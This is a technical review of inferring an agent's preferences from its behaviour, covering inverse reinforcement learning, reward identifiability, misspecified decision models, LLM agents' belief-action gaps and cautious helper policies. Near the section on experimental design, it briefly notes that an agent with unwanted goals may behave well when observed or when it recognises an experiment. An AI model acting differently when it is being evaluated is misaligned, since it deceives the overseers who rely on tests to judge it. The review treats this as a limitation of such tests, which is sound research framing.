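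The 58% probably overstates how many mistakes come from a wrong map. On open ground, two of the four moves are often optimal, so even an unrelated map would make some mistakes look sensible. The model's moves also fit the reconstructed maps less well overall than the real grids. On the reconstructed maps 82.5% of moves were optimal, compared with about 87% on the real grids. Arghal and colleagues got better results when they allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal.

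Arghal and colleagues also added a key to some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of its walks, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Bayesian inference from these walks could assign a reward to the key, although the instructions gave it none. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it values keys or wrongly expects them to be useful.

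### Good information and poor actions

An agent can also have the right information and fail to use it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied 3,194 decisions by the same model on a 9×9 grid with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate the model's belief q about its position, the key and the door. They also used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a value g for each state from the model's moves. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, the belief-action gap is

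R = max_a′ E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))].

For example, suppose an agent is 80% sure it is in the left-hand corridor. Going up is worth 2 if it is and 0 if not, while going down is worth 1 either way. Going up has an expected value of 1.6, so an agent that goes down has a gap of 0.6.

The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned in text. Its moves fitted its estimated beliefs better after reasoning, although the probes located the model less accurately. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately.

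The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 45% of the agent's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Okcu and colleagues also trained the same kind of value model on the best moves instead of the agent's own, and its accuracy rose to 96%. The activations evidently contain enough information to work out good moves, but this doesn't prove that the agent itself had worked them out.

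Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in repeated games with two actions. They used probes to estimate the opponent's strategy from the activations of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. In about 95% of games, the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the information influenced the choices only weakly.

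The models also tended to favour particular action letters. An observer who didn't know the payoffs and assumed the models chose well could mistake a habit of answering "A" for a preference for A's outcome.

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested four language models on a longer task. Each model managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks and tried to keep costs low while hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, came and went. Every week it placed an order and wrote down its reasons. All four models faced the same 50 scenarios.

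To separate poor diagnosis from poor decisions, Deb and Krishnan compared each model with a Bayesian program that had the same weekly observations. They also used a simple ordering rule that ignored all signs of trouble. A model's skill score is

(cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of Bayesian program).

In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so the model's score was 0.26. The overall results were:

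| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models usually identified a problem in the week it began, but two of them did worse on average than the rule that ignored problems. In one scenario, Claude correctly diagnosed a blocked port but counted the 104 units in transit as available stock, although many of them were stuck behind it. It ordered nothing and ended with four weeks of empty shelves. In another, DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure with air freight and large orders, whose costs continued after the canal reopened. An observer who assumed that both models planned well would conclude that Claude gave little weight to avoiding lost sales and DeepSeek gave it a great deal, although both had the same instructions.

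The comparison is not completely fair, because the Bayesian program knew the exact probabilities of each problem and the models had only a verbal description. Each model also ran only once per scenario. But these limitations can't easily explain why models with such similar diagnoses had such different costs.

### Stated reasons and inferred utilities

An observer might try to check an inferred utility function by asking the agent for its reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this with choices between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. They fitted the model

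P(choose A) = σ(b₀ + Σ_f b_f d_f),

where d_f is A's advantage on attribute f, b_f is the weight of that attribute, and b₀ allows for a bias towards the first option. This is the softmax rule with a weighted sum as the utility. If safety has a weight of 1.5 and efficacy 1, and A is one level safer but one level less effective, A's probability is σ(0.5), or 62%. If the model predicts A, safety counts as the main reason.

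Freedman and Toni fitted separate weights for four families of language models, each with and without extended reasoning. The fitted utilities predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. But the attribute a language model reported as most important matched the most important one in the fitted utility only 61.0% of the time. The mismatch could come from the model's report or from the fitted utility, which is an estimate. Other ways of fitting the choices gave the same overall pattern, so the formula alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

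## What observed behaviour cannot settle

Even with the right decision model and unlimited data, an observer may be unable to tell which utility function an agent has. In the bus stop example, three kinds of commuter behaved identically. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether enough behaviour would single out one utility function or leave several that fit equally well.

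### Potential shaping with two states

Suppose a person is always either at home or at a café. Each turn they stay where they are or move to the other place. They have a discount factor of 0.5 and follow the softmax rule with β = 1. Here are two reward functions they might have:

| Move | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 |
| Home to café | 1 | 3 |
| Café to café | 1 | −1 |
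| Café to home | 0 | −4 |

Function 1 describes someone who likes being at the café. Function 2 describes someone who enjoys arriving, dislikes every further turn there, and finds it very unpleasant to leave. These are the Q-values:

| | Stay at home | Go to the café | Stay at the café | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Function 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −3 |

Under both functions, the better choice scores exactly 1 higher than the other in each place. The softmax probabilities depend only on this difference, so both people choose the café 73% of the time. An observer who starts out thinking the two functions equally likely will still think so after watching a million turns.

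Function 2 comes from function 1 by potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for every move:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the state the move leads to, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. In the example, Φ is 0 at home and 4 at the café, so arriving at the café adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the reward. The next move subtracts 4, which is 2 after discounting, so the two changes cancel. Over a whole trajectory, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

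Bajgar and colleagues use a method that turns Q-values into rewards. The observer can raise or lower all the Q-values in any state by the same amount without changing the predicted behaviour, and the method then gives a different reward function that fits the behaviour equally well.

### How many reward functions fit

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set for an agent that follows the maximum causal entropy model. The observer can choose any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then gives the agent those values and the observed policy π:

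R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

An 8×8 grid with four moves has 256 rewards to infer, one for each move in each square. The policy gives three independent probabilities for each square, or 192 numbers, which leaves 64 degrees of freedom. One of these is adding the same constant to every reward, which doesn't affect what the agent does, but the other 63 can change what the observer thinks the agent likes.

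*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the usual softmax over Q-values leaves the same freedom. It also allows the reward to depend on where a move leads, which adds another kind of uncertainty. Suppose a bus takes the person to the café half the time and home otherwise, and catching it has an average reward of 1. The rewards for the two outcomes could be 2 and 0, or 0 and 2, or 100 and −98. The person has to decide before knowing the outcome, so only the average affects the choice. Moves that are impossible in the observed environment can have any reward.

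An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less. If the person always chose the café, the observer would know that it was better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues show that any rewards with the same best actions in every state would then fit the behaviour equally well. An observer who assumes the softmax rule can infer from an agent's mistakes how much better one action is than another, but only if the agent actually follows that rule.

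In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) studies agents whose behaviour changes by an exact Bayesian update when they receive new information. From this change, an observer can infer which actions have become relatively more attractive in a given context, but not the absolute level of their rewards.

### Deadlines and chance

A known deadline can help distinguish the two functions. On the last turn the person has no future to consider, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward. Someone with function 1 goes from home to the café on that turn with the usual 73% probability, while someone with function 2 does so with 95% probability.

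In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study agents that act for a fixed number of turns. If each move has only one possible result and the agent always starts in the same place, its behaviour shows how much better it considers one whole trajectory than another. Working out the reward for each step is harder, because the observer has to separate each step's contribution, which requires sufficiently varied trajectories.

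For example, suppose a driver has to switch between two depots every turn. With a discount factor of 0.5, the observer can add 1 to every reward at the first depot and subtract 2 from every reward at the second without affecting the driver's choices, because the order of visits is fixed. If the driver could also wait at a depot, the order would no longer be fixed. Cao and colleagues extend these results to environments with chance events, assuming that the rewards stay the same from turn to turn and that the observer knows what the final state is worth to the agent.

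Randomness in an agent's environment can completely hide a strong preference. In an example from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. No action makes that state more likely, so the agent behaves exactly like one with no preferences.

### When the differences matter

An observer who only wants to find a good policy for the same environment can usually use any reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Skalse and colleagues therefore identify which differences between reward functions each kind of data leaves unresolved, and check whether those differences matter for each use of the result.

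Potential shaping is also harmless in some new environments. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the observer attaches the extra rewards to the actual moves. If the road to the café closed, people with functions 1 and 2 would still agree on the best action.

Their choices would differ if they became more patient. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra rewards in function 2 no longer cancel, leaving a penalty of (0.9 − 0.5) × 4 = 1.6 for each turn that ends at the café. Subtracting this from the reward of 1 in function 1 gives a net loss of 0.6, so someone with function 2 would choose the café only 35% of the time, compared with 73% for someone with function 1.

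Changes in the transition probabilities matter when the observer has recorded rewards only by state and action, as in Cao and colleagues' formula. The last term in that formula uses the old transition probabilities, so it no longer cancels when the probabilities change.

They matter even more when the reward depends on the outcome. If the bus becomes reliable and always reaches the café, the reward for catching it might be 2, 0, 100 or −98. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, you can choose any average reward for the affected actions and find a reward function that produces it and fits the old behaviour perfectly. Without further assumptions, the old behaviour therefore guarantees nothing about the value of those actions in the new environment.

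An observer must still choose how to act when several reward functions fit the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three approaches: picking any reward function that fits, preparing for the worst one, or averaging over them. Averaging requires a prior, and they show that a uniform prior over rewards favours some behaviours over others.

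In the café example, suppose the four rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the person is extremely patient. Settling at the café and settling at home then each have a prior probability of about 35%, and moving back and forth has about 29%. Staying wherever they are has a probability close to zero, because a very patient person would nearly always gain by moving to the better place. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that make all such policies equally probable. That removes the bias, but the observer's conclusions would still depend on a prior, even with unlimited data.

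### Watching the agent in several environments

Functions 1 and 2 predict the same behaviour when the discount factor is 0.5 but different behaviour when it is 0.9. An observer who saw the person under both conditions could therefore tell the functions apart. If the person chose the café in seven of ten turns with a discount factor of 0.9, this would favour function 1 by nearly 12 to 1.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant if the environments differ in the right way. They may differ in their transition probabilities, discount factors or both. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the condition, two environments are not enough if one potential in the first and another in the second turn the true reward function into the same wrong one.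 *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers three environments, and two agents with different discount factors in the same environment.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's action probabilities exactly. This assumption matters when the environments are similar. If the second discount factor were 0.51 instead of 0.9, someone with function 1 would choose the café 73.1% of the time and someone with function 2 would choose it 72.3% of the time. The observer would need to observe about 12,000 decisions for this difference to equal two standard errors.

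An observer who can design the agent's environments can create one that helps distinguish between explanations of its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, a little less. The observer can move the walls so that x is far away and y is close. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the observer learns that it likes y and roughly how the two rewards compare.

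They also describe a method for an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities. It assumes an agent that always acts optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state:

1. The experimenter puts the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. The preferred states go through to the next round, until one best state remains. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way.
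2. In each remaining state, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. The experimenter changes the odds until the agent is close to indifferent.

Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and a third state is worth 0.3. In the third state, the agent accepts a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state and otherwise the worst, but refuses one with a 25% chance of the best. The third state's value therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and each further gamble halves the range. The experimenter can test all the states at once, so with 64 states, about 19 environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

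Real experimenters have less control. They can build walls for a mouse, but they can't give it an action that takes it instantly to any corner. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose choosing each environment to rule out as many reward functions as possible. They tested this on simulated 10×10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, a standard method had an error above 5 for at least one square, even at the best of many settings. Choosing a series of mazes reduced the error effectively.

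Some uncertainty remains however many environments the observer tries. If the agent is always optimal, multiplying its rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change its behaviour. An agent with no preferences could also behave in the observed way by chance. Amin and Singh reasonably regard rewards that differ only by such a multiple or constant as the same rewards in different units.

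Their other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The agent has to understand each new environment, keep the same rewards throughout and always choose the best action. Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents based on language models meet these conditions. They also point out that an agent with unwanted goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals, so if it recognises an experiment, its behaviour there may not show what it would do elsewhere.

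### When the decision model is unknown

An observer who doesn't know how the agent makes decisions has a much larger problem. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, mistakes and biases. The observer knows only the policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

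Suppose a beginner at chess overlooks a threat and loses the queen. All of these explanations produce the same moves:

| How the player decides | What the player wants | What a coach should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get it but overlooks threats | To win | Point out threats |
| Always does what best serves it | To make exactly these moves | Nothing |
| Always does what serves it worst | To avoid exactly these moves | Suggest other moves |
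| Makes these moves regardless | Nothing | Nothing |
| Works against it but overlooks threats | To lose | Help the player lose |

More games don't help, because the explanations cover what the player would do in every position. Mindermann and Armstrong's argument goes as follows:

1. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The planner can simply ignore the reward function and output the policy.
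2. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever policy a helper follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss.
3. An observer might try to solve this with a prior that favours short descriptions. But a short program can take any planner and reward function that fit, compute the policy, and build the rational, anti-rational or indifferent explanation from it. These three explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest one.
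4. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes little extra code. The player who wants to lose is therefore about as simple as the player who wants to win.
5. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably much longer, because it has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large they are.
6. A simplicity prior will therefore not pick the reasonable explanation.

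The first four steps have proofs, which assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fifth is a conjecture. In support of it, Mindermann and Armstrong point out that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people and within the same person over time. They add that nobody has found a simple way to derive someone's real preferences from their behaviour, despite a long search.

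Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they presumably share some assumptions of this kind.

The standard method makes such an assumption by using softmax with a positive β. A positive β excludes agents that pick the worst actions, and fixing its value also limits how far the observer can explain behaviour as random.

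### Is the reasonable explanation really longer?

A critic replied in 2019 that the argument would prove too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. The same events would also follow from an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, or from initial conditions that contain the whole list and laws that do nothing. Both alternatives can be built from the real theory with a little extra code, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

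The reply is mainly an objection to the fifth step. A reasonable account of a person may be very long and still be the shortest program that produces their behaviour. If people act as they do because they have desires and pursue them imperfectly, a program that describes those desires and imperfections might be shorter than any other. The rational and indifferent explanations would then have to contain that program plus some extra code.

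Under a description-length prior, small differences in length have large effects. Suppose the reasonable explanation takes 10,000 bits and turning it into one of the artificial ones takes 20 more. The prior then favours the reasonable explanation by about a million to one. But if another program produces the same behaviour in 9,900 bits, the artificial explanation built from it takes 9,920 bits, and the prior favours it over the reasonable one by a factor of 2⁸⁰. Mindermann and Armstrong show that the artificial explanations are close to the shortest, which is compatible with either case.

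The reply therefore shows that their conclusion is unproven, but not that the reasonable explanation is the shortest. A complete description of a brain might not divide neatly into desires and a way of pursuing them. The observer would then have to decide which parts of the description to call preferences.

The comparison with physics also has a weakness. Two theories that make the same predictions in every possible experiment are equally useful for prediction, but a helper who separates the reward function from the planner can do opposite things depending on which of two equally predictive explanations it accepts, as the chess coach would. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction between attributing desires to people to predict their behaviour, as Dennett does, and finding out what they want in order to satisfy it.

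The reply is weakest against the reversed explanation, because "maximise wins" and "minimise losses" are about equally long, and either could be a few bits shorter depending on the programming language. A five-bit difference gives odds of only 32 to 1, which is not much protection if a mistake means helping someone lose.

Behaviour alone cannot show that people do not systematically work against their own wishes. The observer has to assume this, which takes only a bit or two of information. Separating mistakes from unusual tastes takes far more. For instance, the observer has to know that paying more for chocolate after thinking of a large number is a bias, while paying more for chocolate that tastes better is not.

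The player could also say, "I wanted to win." This is good evidence if players usually tell the truth about what they want, but the observer is then relying on a model of how players decide what to say. Some assumption about rationality seems unavoidable, though it may not have to be as detailed as Mindermann and Armstrong suggest.

### What a wrong decision model costs

In practice, an observer chooses a roughly correct decision model and hopes that its small errors do little harm. How much harm they do depends on the kind of error.

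In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked when an observer with the wrong decision model would still find a reward function that ranks policies correctly, given unlimited data. A wrong β is harmless in this sense, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. It did mislead the observer on the small grid, where the penalty for each step was fixed and so could not be rescaled with the other rewards.

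Assuming the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of the environment is more serious. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.5 can have a small prize worth 1 now or a large one worth 3 in two turns. The large prize has a present value of 0.75, so with β = 1 they choose the small prize 56% of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the large prize is worth only 0.75 / 0.81, or about 0.93, and concludes that the person likes the small prize better. If both prizes were available at once, the person would choose the large one 88% of the time, but the observer would predict 48%. More observations of the original choice would make the observer more certain of the wrong value.

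In a follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the size of the error and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. This can happen when rewards are long delayed. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98, the observer will overestimate the value of a prize 50 turns away by about 66%.

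Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more mixed conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They constructed small biases in behaviour that led to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards, but they also found reasonable conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, improving the model reliably improves the inference. Tests on simulated and human data supported the theory.

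Small differences in behaviour can greatly change the inferred utilities when an action is rare. With β = 1, an agent that takes one of two actions once in a thousand times appears to prefer the other by 6.9 units of utility. If it takes that action once in a million times, the apparent difference is 13.8. The action's frequency has changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the inferred preference has doubled. A habit of overlooking an option could easily have this effect.

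The observer could try to learn the agent's biases from data instead of assuming them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to act as the planner, then used it to infer rewards from the behaviour of simulated agents with systematic biases. They needed extra information, such as tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the agent was close to optimal, to get around the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong describe.

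Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network was only an approximate planner, and using it in place of an exact one caused a loss much larger than this gain. Shah and colleagues recommended combining flexible learning with knowledge of human biases.

Much of the more recent work also adds one specific limitation to the decision model and infers its strength, as Banerjee and colleagues did in 2025 with drivers' habits of attention. These methods account for the limitation they include, but one that the observer hasn't thought of can still distort the inferred rewards.

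### Signs of trouble

Changing the prior is a simple way to find out what the behaviour has not settled. If two reasonable priors lead to different conclusions and more data doesn't bring them together, the conclusion comes from the priors. In the café example, the probability of function 1 stays at the observer's prior.

Good predictions in the original setting are not enough to show that the decision model is right. The observer who assumed the wrong discount factor predicted the choice between the two prizes perfectly. Changing the delay would have exposed the mistake:

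| Delay before the large prize | Choices of the large prize | Value inferred with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 3.00 |
| One turn | 62% | 1.67 |
| Two turns | 44% | 0.93 |

The prize is the same each time, so its value shouldn't fall as the delay grows. In general, if we infer different rewards from different environments, either the model is wrong or the agent's preferences have changed.

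The mathematics of Cao and colleagues gives a stronger version of this check. On the 8×8 grid, policies from two suitable environments give 384 independent probabilities, but there are only 255 rewards to determine once the constant is fixed. If the model is correct, the probabilities must therefore satisfy 129 further equations. Real data will never satisfy them exactly, but large and persistent discrepancies are a sign that no single reward function explains both policies under the assumed decision model.

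The agent's mistakes can also show that the softmax model doesn't fit. Mistakes are independent under softmax, so the model is wrong for an agent that errs on 20% of its visits to a junction but on 80% of visits that follow a mistake there. If the fitted β falls whenever the problem requires more planning, this suggests that the agent doesn't look far enough ahead. The observer can then repeat the inference with a planner that looks fewer steps ahead and see whether the most probable goal changes.

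Choices between equally good options can expose a preference that the observer's model of the agent leaves out. Arghal and colleagues gave their language model agent grids with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67% of its walks, though an agent that wanted only to reach the goal would have no reason to favour that path. It also reached the goal less often, 71% of the time compared with 76% on the same grids without the key.

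None of these checks can detect the reversed explanation in the chess example. A player who wants to lose and works against that wish makes the same moves in every position as one who wants to win. The observer can rule this out only by assuming that people generally try to get what they want.

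## Using the posterior to predict, help and ask

An observer who only wants to predict an agent's actions can average their probabilities over the posterior. A helper acting on a person's behalf must choose one course of action, even when the best one differs between candidate utility functions.

### Acting on the average reward

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a helper who wants the highest expected value can replace the whole posterior with a single reward function, its average. The proof has four steps:

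1. Fix a policy π, and let T_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under it. The values of the states satisfy V_π = R + γT_πV_π, so V_π = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R.
2. The value of starting in state s is therefore a weighted sum of the rewards, V_π(s) = Σ_s′ w_π(s, s′)R(s′). The weight w_π(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′. It depends on the policy but not on the rewards.
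3. Averaging over the posterior gives E[V_π(s)] = Σ_s′ w_π(s, s′)E[R(s′)]. This is the value π would have if the average reward function were the true one.
4. The best policy for the average reward function therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state.

The same policy also has the smallest expected loss compared with the true optimum, because the value of the true optimum doesn't depend on what the helper does. This holds when the helper adds up the losses from different starting states. Ramachandran and Amir also state the theorem for other ways of combining the losses, such as the square root of the sum of squares. In those cases, the expected loss depends on whether large losses occur together, so the last step of their proof doesn't follow.

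The helper has to plan again in a new environment but can keep the same average. Lazzati and Metelli do this when they extend an expert's behaviour to environments with different transition probabilities or a limit on costs.

The proof also assumes that the helper learns nothing more about the rewards while acting. A helper who can ask a question, or watch how the person reacts, may do better than any policy chosen in advance.

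### When the average is a dangerous guide

Suppose a robot is clearing a desk and finds a pile of loose papers. Its posterior gives a 95% probability that they are scrap, in which case throwing them away is worth 2 to the owner, and a 5% probability that the owner needs them, in which case throwing them away is worth −20. Stacking them neatly is worth 0.5 either way. Throwing them away has an expected value of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9, which is higher than the 0.5 from stacking them.

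Repeating this gamble doesn't make it safer. If the owner keeps loose papers, the robot will be wrong about every pile, so the losses won't average out as they would if each pile were a separate gamble. The expected value also depends on the size of the loss, and would fall to −0.1 if the loss were 40 instead of 20. The robot may never have seen anyone avoid such a loss, and behaviour often provides little evidence about rare disasters, so the robot's estimate of the loss may come mostly from the prior.

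A cautious helper can instead maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. With samples from the posterior, the helper calculates a policy's total reward under each sampled reward function and averages the lowest fraction α of the totals. In the desk example with α = 0.1, half of the worst cases are losses of 20 and half are gains of 2, so throwing the papers away has a CVaR of −9. Stacking them has a CVaR of 0.5. The robot would stack the papers for any α below about 0.73.

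Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as α is lowered towards zero, the policy comes closer to preparing only for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli point out that worst-case planning is computationally hard in general. It also needs a limit on the rewards, because otherwise the worst case is infinitely bad for every policy.

A helper that uses CVaR has to keep the posterior samples and compare policies across them. It can't replace the posterior with a single average reward function, because CVaR is not a weighted sum of rewards.

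### What caution cost on the test grids

Bajgar and colleagues compared average and cautious policies on the 100 random grids they used to test QVIRL. Scores again run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the best policy under the true rewards. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior as a reference, and scores there can exceed 100 because some reward functions in the posterior offer more reward than the true one.

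| Policy | True return | Expected return under the posterior | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

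With QVIRL, caution lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9 and improved the worst cases by only 0.7 points, much less than the standard errors of around 3. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the extremes of the posterior less well than its average, and a CVaR policy depends on those extremes. With ValueWalk's more accurate samples, caution improved the worst cases by 2.2 points without lowering the true return. Caution helped AVRIL most, but only because AVRIL's average-reward policy was worse than acting at random.

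The policy that is optimal for the true rewards does badly under the posterior, with an expected return of 64.0 and a loss in the worst tenth of cases. The demonstrations left most squares unvisited, and under the posterior those squares could have negative rewards. The optimal policy crosses them wherever the true rewards make it worthwhile. A helper who doesn't know the true rewards can't tell which unvisited squares are good, so taking the same route is risky. The helper can learn more about those rewards from more demonstrations, but not from more careful planning.

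### Choosing what to observe next

If demonstrations are expensive, the observer should choose the ones likely to be most useful. A common measure is the expected information gain, which is how much an observation would reduce the uncertainty about the utility function on average:

EIG = H(action) − E_θ[H(action | θ)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about what the agent will do. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew what the agent wanted.

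When the agent on the small grid has reached (2,1), the observer's uncertainty about its next move is 1.77 bits. Of this, 1.53 bits would remain even if the observer knew the goal, because the agent has two equally good moves and sometimes slips. Watching the move therefore gives the observer, on average, 0.24 bits of information about the goal. If the observer could place the agent at (3,1) instead, with A directly south and C directly north, one move would give an average of 0.36 bits.

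An observer who looked only at the first term would wrongly choose (2,1), because the next move is slightly harder to predict there than at (3,1), where the uncertainty is 1.69 bits. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) found in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this mistake can stop learning altogether. Their test grid contained a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the agent chooses among them uniformly at random and its behaviour reveals nothing. An earlier method, which asks for demonstrations where actions are least predictable, chose the jail every time. Two methods based on information gain found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

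The best question to ask also depends on how the answer will be used. Suppose that in one state the first action has a reward of either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second has a reward of 1. In another state, each action's reward is independently 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. An older rule that measures uncertainty about the agent's action probabilities gives the first state 1 bit and the second 0.86 bits, so it selects the first. That choice makes sense for someone who wants to know the rewards, but not for a helper, who already knows that the first action is better in that state.

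Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure for helpers, called PAC-EIG. For each state and each alternative action, it classifies the helper's current choice as correct, approximately correct or wrong. The helper then requests the demonstration that should reveal the most about these classifications. The aim is a "probably approximately correct" policy, one whose expected return is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

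They prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations this takes, the first such guarantee for choosing demonstrations from an agent that makes mistakes. The limit is extremely loose. For a 10×10 grid with four moves, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. It shows that the method will eventually finish, but it isn't a useful estimate of how quickly.

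In practice, a version that gives more weight to states the helper expects to visit met the ε = δ = 0.1 standard on 10×10 grids after about 50 single-action demonstrations. These grids had only two starting squares, so large parts of the grid hardly mattered.

An alternative approach chooses the starting state from which the helper's current policy risks the largest loss. However, the cause of that loss may lie further along the route, where a question would be more useful. On the 10×10 grids, this approach left larger losses than the weighted version of PAC-EIG. On 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, it did about as well as the information-based methods.

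All of these rules need a trustworthy posterior. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues used expected information gain to choose up to 30 short demonstrations. QVIRL learned nearly as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. On the simulated spacecraft task, using QVIRL to choose starting points from 100 candidates worked much better than choosing at random, whether the choice was based on information gain or risk.

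### Choosing the environment

Some uncertainty about the expert's reward remains however many demonstrations the observer collects in one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the observer choose the next environment in which to watch the expert.

The method measures how strongly the best policy in each environment would respond to a change in each part of the reward function, and compares this with the information already collected. Suppose earlier demonstrations have provided 10 units of information about the reward for speed and 1 unit about the reward for safety. One environment would add 5 units about speed, an increase of 50%, and another would add 1 unit about safety, an increase of 100%. The method chooses the second environment, although it provides less information in total.

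The comparison depends on the current estimate of the rewards, which is unreliable at first, so the method begins by cycling through all the environments. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the largest loss in any of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. There may be additional error in a new environment if its best policy depends on parts of the reward function that none of the available environments reveal.

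They tested the method on sets of ten small environments with 20 states each. After 100 demonstrations, they planned with the inferred rewards in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the largest loss, multiplied by 100. The environments in "evenly varied" sets all differed to a similar degree, while "unevenly varied" sets had some that were nearly redundant and others that were unusual.

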